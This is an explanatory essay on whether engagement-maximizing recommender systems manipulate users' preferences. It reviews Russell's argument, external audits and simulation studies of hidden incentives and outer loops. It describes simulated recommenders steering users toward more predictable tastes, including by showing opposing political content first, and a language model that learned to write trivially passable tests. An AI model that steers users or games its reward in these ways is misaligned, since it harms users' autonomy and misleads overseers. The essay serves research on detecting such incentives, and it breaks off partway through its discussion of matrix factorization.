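# What recommendation drift audits show about whether engagement-maximizing recommenders manipulate user preferences

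## What is claimed and what audits measure

A recommender chooses which items (videos, posts, products) to show each user. Recommenders produce the YouTube homepage and the TikTok feed. Companies usually train them to raise engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. Some AI researchers argue that a recommender rewarded for engagement will learn to make its users easier to satisfy by changing what they want. Other researchers have audited YouTube and TikTok from outside, recording what the platforms recommend over time. Their results are mixed, and the drift they find is often weak. Whether that counts against the argument depends on what it claims and what an audit can record.

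### Training on engagement

In outline, the platform logs what it showed each user and what the user did next. A model trained on a very large number of these records estimates how likely a user is to click on an item, or how long they will watch it. When the user opens the app, the system scores a set of candidate items and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. It then logs the user's response for use in later training.

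A recommender's effects depend largely on which behaviour the company counts as success. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes YouTube's move from click-through rate (the share of displayed items that people click) to watch time. On one account, optimizing for clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles, and watch time was a better sign that viewers found a video worth finishing. YouTube was also trying to make its advertising profitable at scale when it made the change. Platforms have since converged on similar signals, including dwell time, completion rate, shares and comments.

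A preference is what a user would choose from a given set of items, as distinct from what the system shows them. None of these signals is a preference. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the usual assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what people want, but argues that in high-volume settings the signals mostly reflect fast, reactive responses. In an example from *Recommended Selves* (2026), someone watches video *y* and skips video *x*. They may prefer videos like *y*, or they may have no preference between the two and have watched *y* because it was eye-catching. A recommender that has only behavioural data cannot distinguish these cases, and will probably offer more videos like *y* either way. The economist Amartya Sen made the general point in the 1970s that learning what people prefer requires sources besides their choices,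 such as introspection and discussion.

### A changed feed and a changed person

Recommendation drift is a change over time in the kind of content a recommender offers an account. Preference shift is a change over time in what a person wants, regardless of what the system shows them. Either can happen without the other. A feed can change while the user's preferences stay the same, because the company altered its ranking rules or the user once clicked on something odd. When a person's preferences change, for example because they had a child, the feed may take weeks to reflect the change.

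In practice, a change in what a recommender shows is easy to confuse with a change in what users prefer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. People behaved differently during the campaign, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and reallocated their feeds across content categories. Engagement stayed changed after the campaign ended. The pattern of the changes pointed to the recommender's adaptation as a mechanism, but an observer with only the engagement figures might well have concluded that the campaign had persuaded people.

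What an audience watches on average can change without any user's preferences changing. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish a change in a given user's interests from a change in who uses the system. Their example is a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. The average reader becomes more extreme, although nobody has changed their mind. Both kinds of change can be auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs.

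### Russell's argument

The best-known version of the manipulation argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considers content-selection algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on the items presented. He writes that the solution "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they like to click on. The system can feed a more predictable user items that they are likely to click on, which brings in more revenue, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. Russell concludes that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximize its reward. The consequences he lists include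 the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

A recommender can get more clicks from a viewer whose preferences are easier to predict. In a simple example with ten categories of video, one viewer clicks on 10% of the videos in every category, while another clicks on 55% in one category and 5% in each of the other nine. If the feed draws equally from all ten categories, both viewers click on 10 videos per 100, since (55 + 9 × 5) / 10 = 10. But a recommender that has found the second viewer's favourite category can fill the feed with it and get 55 clicks per 100, while it gets only 10 from the first viewer whatever it shows. It would therefore gain 45 clicks per 100 videos if it could turn the first kind of viewer into the second.

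A click-maximizing recommender benefits from viewers who will click on some identifiable kind of content nearly every time. Predictability alone is not enough, because a viewer who never clicks is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. Russell's political premise is that people with extreme views are more often predictable clickers, which is an empirical claim and could be wrong.

An endnote in the book narrows the argument. Russell concedes there that a simple supervised learning algorithm, which learns from past examples to predict clicks, may not have this effect. It may if the company adds A/B testing, trying variants on different groups of users and keeping whichever scores better. Bandit algorithms, which try options and shift towards those that perform better, will have the effect if they use some representation of the user's state or the history of the user's interactions.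 Reinforcement learning, which learns actions that maximize reward, will have it under the same condition. The main text reads as a claim about social media algorithms in general, but the endnote limits it to particular kinds of learning algorithm, and whether platforms use those kinds is a separate question.

In a later interview for a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell said that the algorithm represents each person as a click history, perhaps their last hundred or thousand interactions. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next item given that history, that maximizes the long-term rate of clicking. He based his claim that algorithms have learnt to manipulate people on mathematical models that he and his colleagues had built. The companies hold the real data, and he called the outside evidence suggestive but not conclusive. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of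 Control* describes the same mechanism but makes a weaker claim about its consequences, saying that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. *If We Succeed* (2022) states the worry in its most general form, that human preferences are plastic and a machine may gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Four claims in one

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes. The doubt was about the present. Making people more predictable is hard, so with current algorithms any gain from it should disappear beneath the noise and beneath the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. A commenter with the username reallyeli raised a different doubt. Perhaps people click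 on extreme political content, so a click-maximizer feeds it to them, and no further explanation is necessary. These objections aim at different parts of the argument, which makes it useful to take the argument apart:

1. Exposure: the system changes what people see.
2. Influence: what they see changes what they want.
3. Selection: the system selects items because of that change.
4. Direction: the change is towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

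Take one viewer, Ines, who starts out watching beginners' exercise videos.

Over six months her feed fills up with clips about ultramarathons and extreme fasting, and she watches a fair number of them because they are there and autoplay is on. If someone had shown her the same fifty videos in January and June, and she had picked the beginners' routines both times, the exposure claim would be true but the influence claim would be false. The same holds if the feed merely introduced her to a channel she would have chosen in January had she known about it. zdgroff stresses this difference between giving people information and changing what they want. Another commenter on the post, Ozzie Gooen, thought the line was thin and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on. The distinction is clear enough for exercise videos but often won't be for politics.

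Now suppose the running films do change her tastes, and in June she picks an ultramarathon documentary from the same fifty. The influence claim is then true, but the selection claim can still be false, because the recommender may have ranked videos only by how long she was likely to watch the next one. Running films scored well with viewers like her, so it would have shown her the same films even if they had no effect on her tastes. Similarly, in reallyeli's alternative, people do become more radical in a self-reinforcing cycle, but as a by-product. The comment also contains a good test, which is to ask whether training would still have produced the same model if extreme content did not make people more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, since extreme content gets clicks in the short term too.

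Even simpler systems can produce the same feed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) starts from four assumptions: users favour items near the top of a ranking, they prefer like-minded content, those with more extreme views engage more actively, and items that attract more clicks move up the ranking. Under these assumptions, a ranking system can amplify extremism without learning how its users' tastes will change.

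The selection claim is true only if the later change in Ines is part of the reason the item scored well. Suppose the recommender counts return visits over several months, and it shows her certain documentaries because they reliably turn casual viewers into enthusiasts who come back. She becomes an enthusiast, opens the app every day, and turns down nine out of ten of the videos it offers because she now knows what a good one looks like. The system has selected for a change in her and gained from it, but the direction claim is false because she is harder to please with any given video than she was before.

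For Russell's full claim to hold, Ines's interests would instead have to narrow until she would watch almost any clip about fasting, and the system would have to have steered her that way because such viewers are easy to choose clips for.

### What each kind of audit can reach

A sock puppet is an automated account that follows fixed rules so that researchers can record what the platform recommends to it. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100,000 sock puppets, each on 100 videos of one political leaning, played for 30 seconds each. They then recorded each account's homepage and followed its up-next recommendations. A sock puppet is good for isolating exposure because no person is making choices, but it has no preferences that recommendations could influence.

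A panel log study uses the recorded browsing of real, consenting users. It captures what they actually see, along with changes in their viewing that might be signs of influence. But Haroon and colleagues point out that such logs cannot separate the recommender's contribution from the user's own actions.

A counterfactual bot replays a real user's viewing history and then follows only recommendations, and researchers compare its path with what the user went on to watch. This separates the recommender's effect from the user's later choices, so it measures exposure for realistic accounts, but not how that exposure influences users. The replayed history may already reflect earlier recommendations.

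None of the three can test for selection, which concerns why an item scored well. A system that ranks videos by immediate watch time could give an account the same list as one that ranks them by how they will change the viewer. Direction is nearly as hard to test, because it requires measuring how easily the same person was satisfied before and after.

### The puzzle

Audits often find weak drift, and sometimes drift towards mainstream content. Haroon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement among audits to method. They argue that puppets with no viewing history understate the problem, and their own trained puppets were recommended increasingly radical videos. Overall, though, the audit results are far from what Russell describes in his opening chapter.

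One can take this at face value. If recommenders gained from moving people to the extremes, accounts that keep following recommendations should end up there, since the platforms have enormous amounts of data and years of tuning. Where they don't, the most likely explanation may be zdgroff's, that catering to existing tastes raises engagement so much more that recommenders have little to gain from changing them.

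Alternatively, the audits may not measure what the theory is about. They mostly record exposure, often along a political scale that the researchers chose, while the distinctive parts of Russell's claim are selection and direction. An easily satisfied viewer also doesn't have to be an extreme one. Someone who will watch any popular comedy clip is about as easy to serve as a committed partisan, even if, as Russell thought, it is hard to imagine a category of articles that die-hard centrists would reliably click on. A recommender that shaped preferences might produce comedy fans more easily than partisans. If so, drift towards the mainstream doesn't count against the theory.

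The problem with this defence is that if drift to the extremes, drift to the mainstream and no drift at all are equally compatible with the theory, no audit of feeds can test it. A testable prediction has to start by specifying when a recommender gains anything by changing its users, and which changes would gain it the most.

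## When a learner gains by changing its users

Suppose a recommender chooses between two items each time a user opens an app. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.50, however often they have seen it. They click on item B with probability 0.30 at first, but each showing makes them like it more and raises the probability by 0.05, up to 0.75. A myopic recommender, which counts only the immediate response, will always show A because 0.50 is more than 0.30.

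Over nine showings, though, B's click probability climbs from 0.30 to 0.70 and averages 0.50, so always showing B yields 4.5 expected clicks, the same as always showing A. Over 30 showings, B yields 20.25 expected clicks and A yields 15. Whether the recommender gains by changing this user's taste therefore depends on its optimization horizon, which is how far ahead it counts reward when choosing what to show now.

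Many learning algorithms set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A click now counts for 1, a click one showing later counts for γ, a click two showings later for γ², and so on. Over an unlimited run, always showing B is worth as much as showing an item with a constant click probability of

0.30 + 0.05 × (γ + γ² + … + γ⁹)

This value is 0.30 when γ is 0 and about 0.58 when γ is 0.9. It passes 0.50, the value of always showing A, when γ is about 0.83. Below that, the recommender does better by leaving the user's tastes alone.

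The answer depends on how tastes change. If the user warmed to B ten times more slowly, B would need 81 showings to catch up with A, and γ would have to exceed about 0.98. If A grew on the user as fast as B does, up to the same ceiling, B would never catch up, and a far-sighted recommender would choose the same item as a myopic one. In this example, steering benefits the recommender only if the less popular item has more room to grow than the current favourite and grows quickly enough for the recommender's horizon.

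A myopic recommender can also end up showing B by accident. If it occasionally tries random items and happens to show B five times, the user's click probability for B reaches 0.55. A recommender that tracks this probability will then switch to B permanently. Both the feed and the user's tastes have drifted, even though training did not reward the change.

### Learning and steering

If a company scores a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the score can rise because the predictions get better or because the users get easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of research on predictions that alter what they predict, writes these as two parts of a sum. Let D(φ) be the data that people produce under the current model φ, and D(θ) the data they would produce under a new model θ. The new model's error once the company deploys it is

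Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on people as they are now, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in error that comes from people responding to the new model. When the bracket is negative, the model has changed people in a way that lowers its error.

Routine retraining targets only the first term. The company fits a model to the data people produced under the previous model, deploys it, and repeats. If people respond only mildly to a change of model, and some other mathematical conditions hold, this process settles at a stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data that results from deploying it. Another model might have even lower error because it makes people more predictable, but retraining doesn't search for one. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the same split to firms, and finds that how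 much a firm can gain by steering people depends on its power over the behaviour it predicts.

Krueger and colleagues studied what makes a learning system pursue the second kind of gain. They distinguish two forms of auto-induced distributional shift. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the system, written as a change in P(x), where x is the user. Concept shift is a change in a given user's interests, written as a change in P(y|x), the probability that the user clicks on a given thing. Item B's growing appeal is concept shift. The paper's example is the illusory truth effect, in which people who have seen a fake news story once rate it as more accurate when they see it again. Neither form is bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and doing so changes its own data.

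Whether a learner gains from covariate shift depends on how its performance is measured. Suppose two users each receive 100 recommendations, and one clicks on 60 while the other clicks on 20. If the second user leaves, the average click rate rises from 40% to 60%, but total clicks fall from 80 to 60. Driving away hard-to-please users therefore helps a system judged on average accuracy but hurts one judged on total engagement.

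### Present, revealed and pursued

The paper's most useful contribution to the argument over recommenders is its distinction between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

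If a company judges its recommender by a month's clicks, there is an incentive to build up users' taste for item B. Training with γ at 0 should hide that incentive. Training with γ at 0.95 reveals it, but the recommender may still not pursue it, perhaps because hardly anyone in the training data has seen B ten times. Krueger and colleagues add that other incentives may dominate, or that the effects of a recommendation on users may be too hard to predict. Machine-learning researchers routinely hide incentives on purpose. For example, they keep test data away from a model because it would score better by fitting that data directly.

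Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a decision-maker can have an incentive to control a variable only if, in a diagram of causes and effects, a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the objective. Such a path exists for a system that selects posts to maximize clicks over some period, because the posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. The designers could remove the path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of for actual clicks.

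Nearly any recommender that people use more than once meets this criterion, because the posts it shows can change users' opinions, and those opinions can change what they click later. Carey and colleagues assume a system capable enough to exploit any such path. Russell's argument is persuasive mostly as a case that the incentive is present. Whether training reveals the incentive and whether any recommender pursues it are separate questions that depend on the learning algorithm.

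### Two tests for a hidden incentive

When a learner ignores an incentive, it is hard to know whether the training hid the incentive or the learner was too weak to act on it. To separate these explanations, Krueger and colleagues built environments so simple that any learner should act on an incentive its training reveals. They called these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

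The supervised-learning test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for both is the best it can do at any single step. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is either σ² or zero, depending on a state the learner doesn't observe. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the variance of y₁ is zero at the next step.

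Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes σ² from the loss one step later. If σ² is larger than 0.25, a learner that keeps doing this has a lower total loss over time than one that predicts zero. But it has made one prediction worse to make the world easier to predict, and the designers want it to keep predicting zero.

In the second test, a reinforcement learning agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

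| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting gives the agent 1/2 more reward than cooperating, but it also moves the agent to the upper row for the next round, where rewards are 1 lower. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2. As with item B, the better choice depends on the horizon, and here the break-even discount factor is 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should defect, and one that mostly cooperates fails the test. Cooperation counts as failure because it stands for anything that gives up reward now for more reward later, which for a recommender would include changing its users.

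Learners passed both tests under plain training. Gradient descent on the prediction problem and a standard reinforcement-learning method on the game almost never produced the far-sighted behaviour. The learners often failed when the experimenters added a second process on top of this training.

### How an outer loop lets the future back in

That second process is an outer loop, a slower procedure that selects among learners or settings by their results. The paper's main outer loop is population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, it ranks them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. The experimenters changed neither the loss nor the rewards, and they kept the game's discount factor at 0.

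In the prediction problem, gradient descent pushes the prediction for y₂ towards zero because it treats the current state as fixed. The outer loop only ranks the learners by their loss. If one learner's prediction for y₂ has risen above 0.5, its y₁ has become trivial to predict, so its loss is low and the outer loop copies it, whether or not any learner planned this.

Failures were more common with short intervals between rankings, which give the outer loop more chances to act. They were also more common with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying (the game used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000). The experimenters expected both patterns and suspected that two different mechanisms were involved.

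The obvious mechanism is that a learner's earlier actions have had consequences by the end of an interval, and these affect its ranking. To isolate this, the experimenters replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximize its total reward over the interval. The learner cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it ranked the learners after every step, because a learner's current behaviour is correlated with its previous behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably earning the better row of rewards. The paper's appendix describes five cooperators, each earning 0, one of which switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy earns 1/2, because the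 learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original earns −1/2. If the example is extended by one round, both defectors earn −1/2, and the outer loop starts to overwrite them with cooperators.

Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, can fail through correlation alone, with no outer loop. When its discount factor γ is 0, it gives future rewards no weight. It keeps an average of the reward that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But it mostly repeats itself, choosing at random only 10% of the time, so its record contains many zeros from cooperating after cooperating and many rewards of −1/2 from defecting after defecting. The two averages can end up almost equal. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating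 about 80–90% of the time.

This failure occurred in 10 of 30 runs overall, and only because the experimenters started each agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. The result is good evidence that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but weak evidence that such failures are common.

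The outer loop matters more for recommenders because companies have outer loops of their own. The LessWrong post *non myopia stories* suggests treating engineers' adjustments to a training set-up as one. Engineers try several versions and keep the one with the best results, which may include effects that weren't counted in any version's training. Russell's endnote makes the same exception for A/B testing. The post expresses doubt about whether this selection is strong enough to matter, since engineers compare far fewer candidates than population-based training does. Smaller populations failed the unit tests less often, which supports that doubt.

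More recent work with language models supports the view that the horizon matters. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model write test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. They rewarded correct tests but didn't check how much the tests covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the first step with reward from the second, taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. When they trained each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's judgement of its future usefulness, the model wrote better tests, and its code did better on tests it hadn't written. The model could learn to write trivial tests again, however, if the overseer's judgement depended on actual outcomes. A recommender with a one-step horizon could likewise be far-sighted if its reward for each step already included later results.

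### A toy news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network picks an article type for the top slot. The user then clicks on an article according to their interests. Afterwards, that type of user becomes more loyal in proportion to their interest in the top article (covariate shift) and more interested in that article's topic (concept shift).

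Each of the 20 trials trained 20 learners at a time, with and without population-based training, using the same random seeds for both. Population-based training ranked the learners every ten steps by how accurately they predicted clicks. With this training, accuracy rose faster, the user base and users' interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. In a typical run, a single type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

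More accurate recommenders might cause more drift for reasons unrelated to incentives, so the important comparison is between learners of equal accuracy. Learners with the outer loop caused more shift of both kinds than learners without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%. Only the more accurate learners, then, behaved as if they had found that they could score higher by changing their users.

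The experimenters programmed the simulated users to grow fonder of whatever they see, so the simulation is not evidence that real people do. It can only show whether a change in training leads to more of a shift that the rule already makes possible. Even that result held only when user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, ran a version of the same simulation with 100 random seeds and removed the incentive to change users' interests. Their outer loop ranked the learners by how they would have scored if the recommendations had not affected those interests. In one variant, it used users' initial interests. Learners could still gain by earning users' loyalty. Interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, so the incentive had caused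 some of the drift.

Some of the drift had causes other than the incentive to change users. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users grew to like whatever they were shown. Accurate recommenders caused more, with or without the incentive, because they kept showing people the same few topics. Farquhar and colleagues also mention a possibility much like reallyeli's, that the content a person finds most interesting may happen to radicalize them.

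Krueger and colleagues had tried their own remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from anything it has done there. This worked well in the unit tests, although with ten learners and a ranking after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it had no noticeable effect on drift. The copies of the site diverge, and what works for one set of users stops working for the next. When Farquhar and colleagues tried context swapping, drift was slower at first but ended up greater, because the swapping eventually made the learners more accurate.

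### Weak learners and weak drift

If these results carry over to real platforms, a weak recommender should not steer users, however strong the incentive. It will still cause some incidental drift, as the random recommender did. Weak drift in an audit may therefore mean that steering wouldn't increase engagement on that platform, that training hides the incentive to steer, or that the recommender isn't good enough to exploit it. The 60% threshold comes from one small simulation and can't be converted into a figure for YouTube.

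This makes the theory hard to refute, probably too hard if its defenders can always reply that the recommender was too weak. But that reply gets less convincing as recommenders improve. The theory also predicts that, among strong recommenders of equal accuracy, those with a longer horizon or an outer loop should change their users more, mainly towards things that users can quickly come to like more than their current favourites. If researchers compared such recommenders where tastes do move quickly and found no difference, that would count heavily against the theory. Strong drift without such a comparison would be poor evidence for it, since a myopic recommender can also produce strong drift.

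## What simulated recommenders do to simulated users

In a simulation, researchers can change a recommender's horizon and nothing else, and they can look up what each user wants at any moment. Researchers outside a real platform can do neither. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses both abilities to compare a myopic recommender with one that plans ahead. The simulation quantifies an argument made by Russell, who is a coauthor.

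### Users who are easier to predict in some places

In the simulation, every item and every user's current preference is a point on a circle. The engagement a user gets from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 on opposite sides. At each step the recommender shows a mix of items and the user picks one, usually one close to their preference.

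How reliably users pick items near their own position on the circle depends on that position. Carroll and colleagues set this reliability to peak at 80° and 270°, with the 270° peak four times higher. Under their choice rule, users choosing from an even mix of all items have an average engagement of about 0.45 at 80° and about 0.86 at 270°. The recommender therefore gains from having users at 270° because their choices are more predictable, which is the reason Russell gave.

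Users' preferences also move, following a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. Users drift towards the preferences that would serve them best given the feed they expect, and they expect the next feed to contain more of whatever was most common in the last one. A recommender that keeps showing content from one part of the circle can therefore make it convenient for users to like that content. Users start at around 130°, 50° from the weaker attractor and 140° from the stronger one.

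The experimenters trained both recommenders with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, setting the discount factor to 0 for the myopic one and 0.99 for the other. They then valued the items that users chose in three ways: by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had at that point with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues call the changes under a random feed natural preference shifts, and use them as an approximation to life without a recommender. They also trained penalized versions, whose reward added up all three values, so that engagement counted for less if it depended on having changed the user. The totals, averaged over 1,000 runs, were:

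| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but what it led users to choose would have had no value under their initial preferences. It gathered users around the stronger attractor, although most would have drifted to the weaker one with a random feed. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less.

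The penalty worked, but it cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, below even that of the ordinary myopic recommender. That is a loss of about 30%, which a company would notice, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight.

Comparing users with how they would have changed without a recommender is a good idea, because people's tastes change anyway. But a random feed is an odd stand-in for no recommender, because it also changes users' preferences, and in this simulation it moved them to the other attractor. The measures also penalize changes that users might welcome, such as a new love of opera that a random feed would never have led to. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and present their measures as a cautious way of flagging shifts for a closer look.

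The more serious limitation is that the researchers chose the setup so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences. They say so, and add that "not all real settings will necessarily have that property." In their simulation, the stronger attractor is worth reaching and close enough to reach in a short run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarded only for engagement, can find a way to steer users when doing so increases engagement. It gives no evidence about how often steering would increase engagement on real platforms.

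Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a platform could detect such shifts from its own logs. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, and gave it the correct rule for how preferences turn into choices. The model correctly ranked the penalized planner above the unpenalized one. But by natural shifts it scored the unpenalized planner at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The estimate made a harmful recommender look fairly harmless, even with complete logs and the correct choice rule.

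### Showing people the other side first

A recommender can steer users without showing them more of the content it will later benefit from. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained one that steered users by showing them the opposite kind of content.

They begin with a causal diagram of the kind that Carey and colleagues use, and add a variable, θ, for interests that the click record doesn't capture. In their example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends were in the photos, so an article on federal politics will probably do better with Alice. The diagram contains a path

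recommendation → θ → later clicks → reward

alongside the path that designers intend, which runs from recommendations to clicks without passing through any change in the user.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can affect θ at some point and would increase its expected reward by doing so (Definition 1). A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences (Definition 2). Learnable tampering is close to what Krueger and colleagues call a present incentive, and exploited tampering is close to what they call a pursued one.

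But Definition 2 covers more than steering. In the earlier example, a myopic recommender switched to item B after showing it a few times by accident. If users' tastes never changed, the same training would have kept it on item A. By Definition 2, the recommender therefore exploits user tampering, even though training never rewarded it for changing users' tastes.

The experiment has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user and earns 1 for each click. It sees only how often it has shown each source and how often the user clicked. The five types of user start with these click probabilities:

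| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing or right-wing user receives an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

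Suppose that factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left user only left-wing articles gets an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing them seven right-wing articles first gets only 0.7 clicks from those seven, but it raises their probability of clicking left-wing articles to the cap, so the other 23 recommendations get 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. A myopic recommender would never do this, because the first right-wing article gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one would.

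Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, in a simple form that provably converges on the best policy. The trained recommender showed left-wing users mainly centrist and left-wing articles for about the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's type. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists' tastes don't change in this simulation, and the recommender showed them what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with partisan users of types that were not in the training data.

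The recommender's gain from tampering is less clear. A crude baseline, which recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative policy when a safer one would have done about as well. But the baseline's random recommendations include some from the opposing side, so it also polarizes users by accident, and comparing the two doesn't isolate the gain from tampering.

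An audit designed to detect like-minded drift would give misleading results for this feed. In the second quarter, a left-wing account gets mostly right-wing articles, which the audit would count as balance. Auditors who stopped halfway through would conclude that the recommender moves partisans away from their own side. An average over the whole session would include the like-minded articles from the second half, but the opposing articles would partly cancel them out.

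All this depends on the assumption that opposing content polarizes people, and the evidence for that is mixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite a 2018 study in which the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other political side. After a month, Republicans had become more conservative, but any shift among Democrats was small and statistically uncertain. By contrast, in a 2021 Facebook field experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, people offered news from the opposing side ended up with less negative views of the opposing party than people offered news from their own side. Levy found no effect on their political opinions.

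A real recommender that tried this tactic might therefore lose clicks with many users. The general lesson holds even without the backlash, because Q-learning used the only way the simulation offered to change users. With a different way to change them, the feed would follow a different sequence, so auditors would need to know roughly what changes people's preferences to know what to look for.

### Drift without planning

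Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender also moved its users, and older work explains how that happens. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user with a separate level of interest in each of 100 items, five of which the recommender shows at each step. When the user clicks on an item, their interest in it rises by a small amount that is specific to the item, and when they pass over it, their interest falls by the same amount. (For some items the effect runs the other way.)

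One simulated recommender knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the top five items. It didn't plan ahead, but the user's interests still moved a long way and narrowed to a handful of items. Two bandit algorithms, which had to learn the user's interests from clicks, had the same effect more slowly. Random recommendations also shifted interests, but much more slowly still. The fastest drift by far came from a recommender that picked items by how quickly interest in them changes, which is also the way to get the most engagement in the long run. Planning ahead made the drift much faster, but an observer would have seen the feed narrow with or without it.

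Adding a little random noise to the myopic recommender's choices sped up the drift, because users then came across items that grew on them faster than their initial favourites did. A steady supply of new items slowed the drift, since the recommender showed each item less often. With enough new items, the bandits and the random recommender stopped causing runaway drift, but the two recommenders with perfect knowledge still caused it. This may be only partly reassuring for real platforms, because although YouTube gets new videos all the time, an "item" in this model can also be a whole category, and new categories are much rarer.

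*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) objects that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use people's responses to one item to predict their responses to similar ones. The paper studies matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and each item by a list of numbers and predicts clicks from how well the lists match. It assumes that exposure strengthens people's views, so that users always like the items they are expected to like slightly more than matrix factorization predicts, and the rest slightly less.

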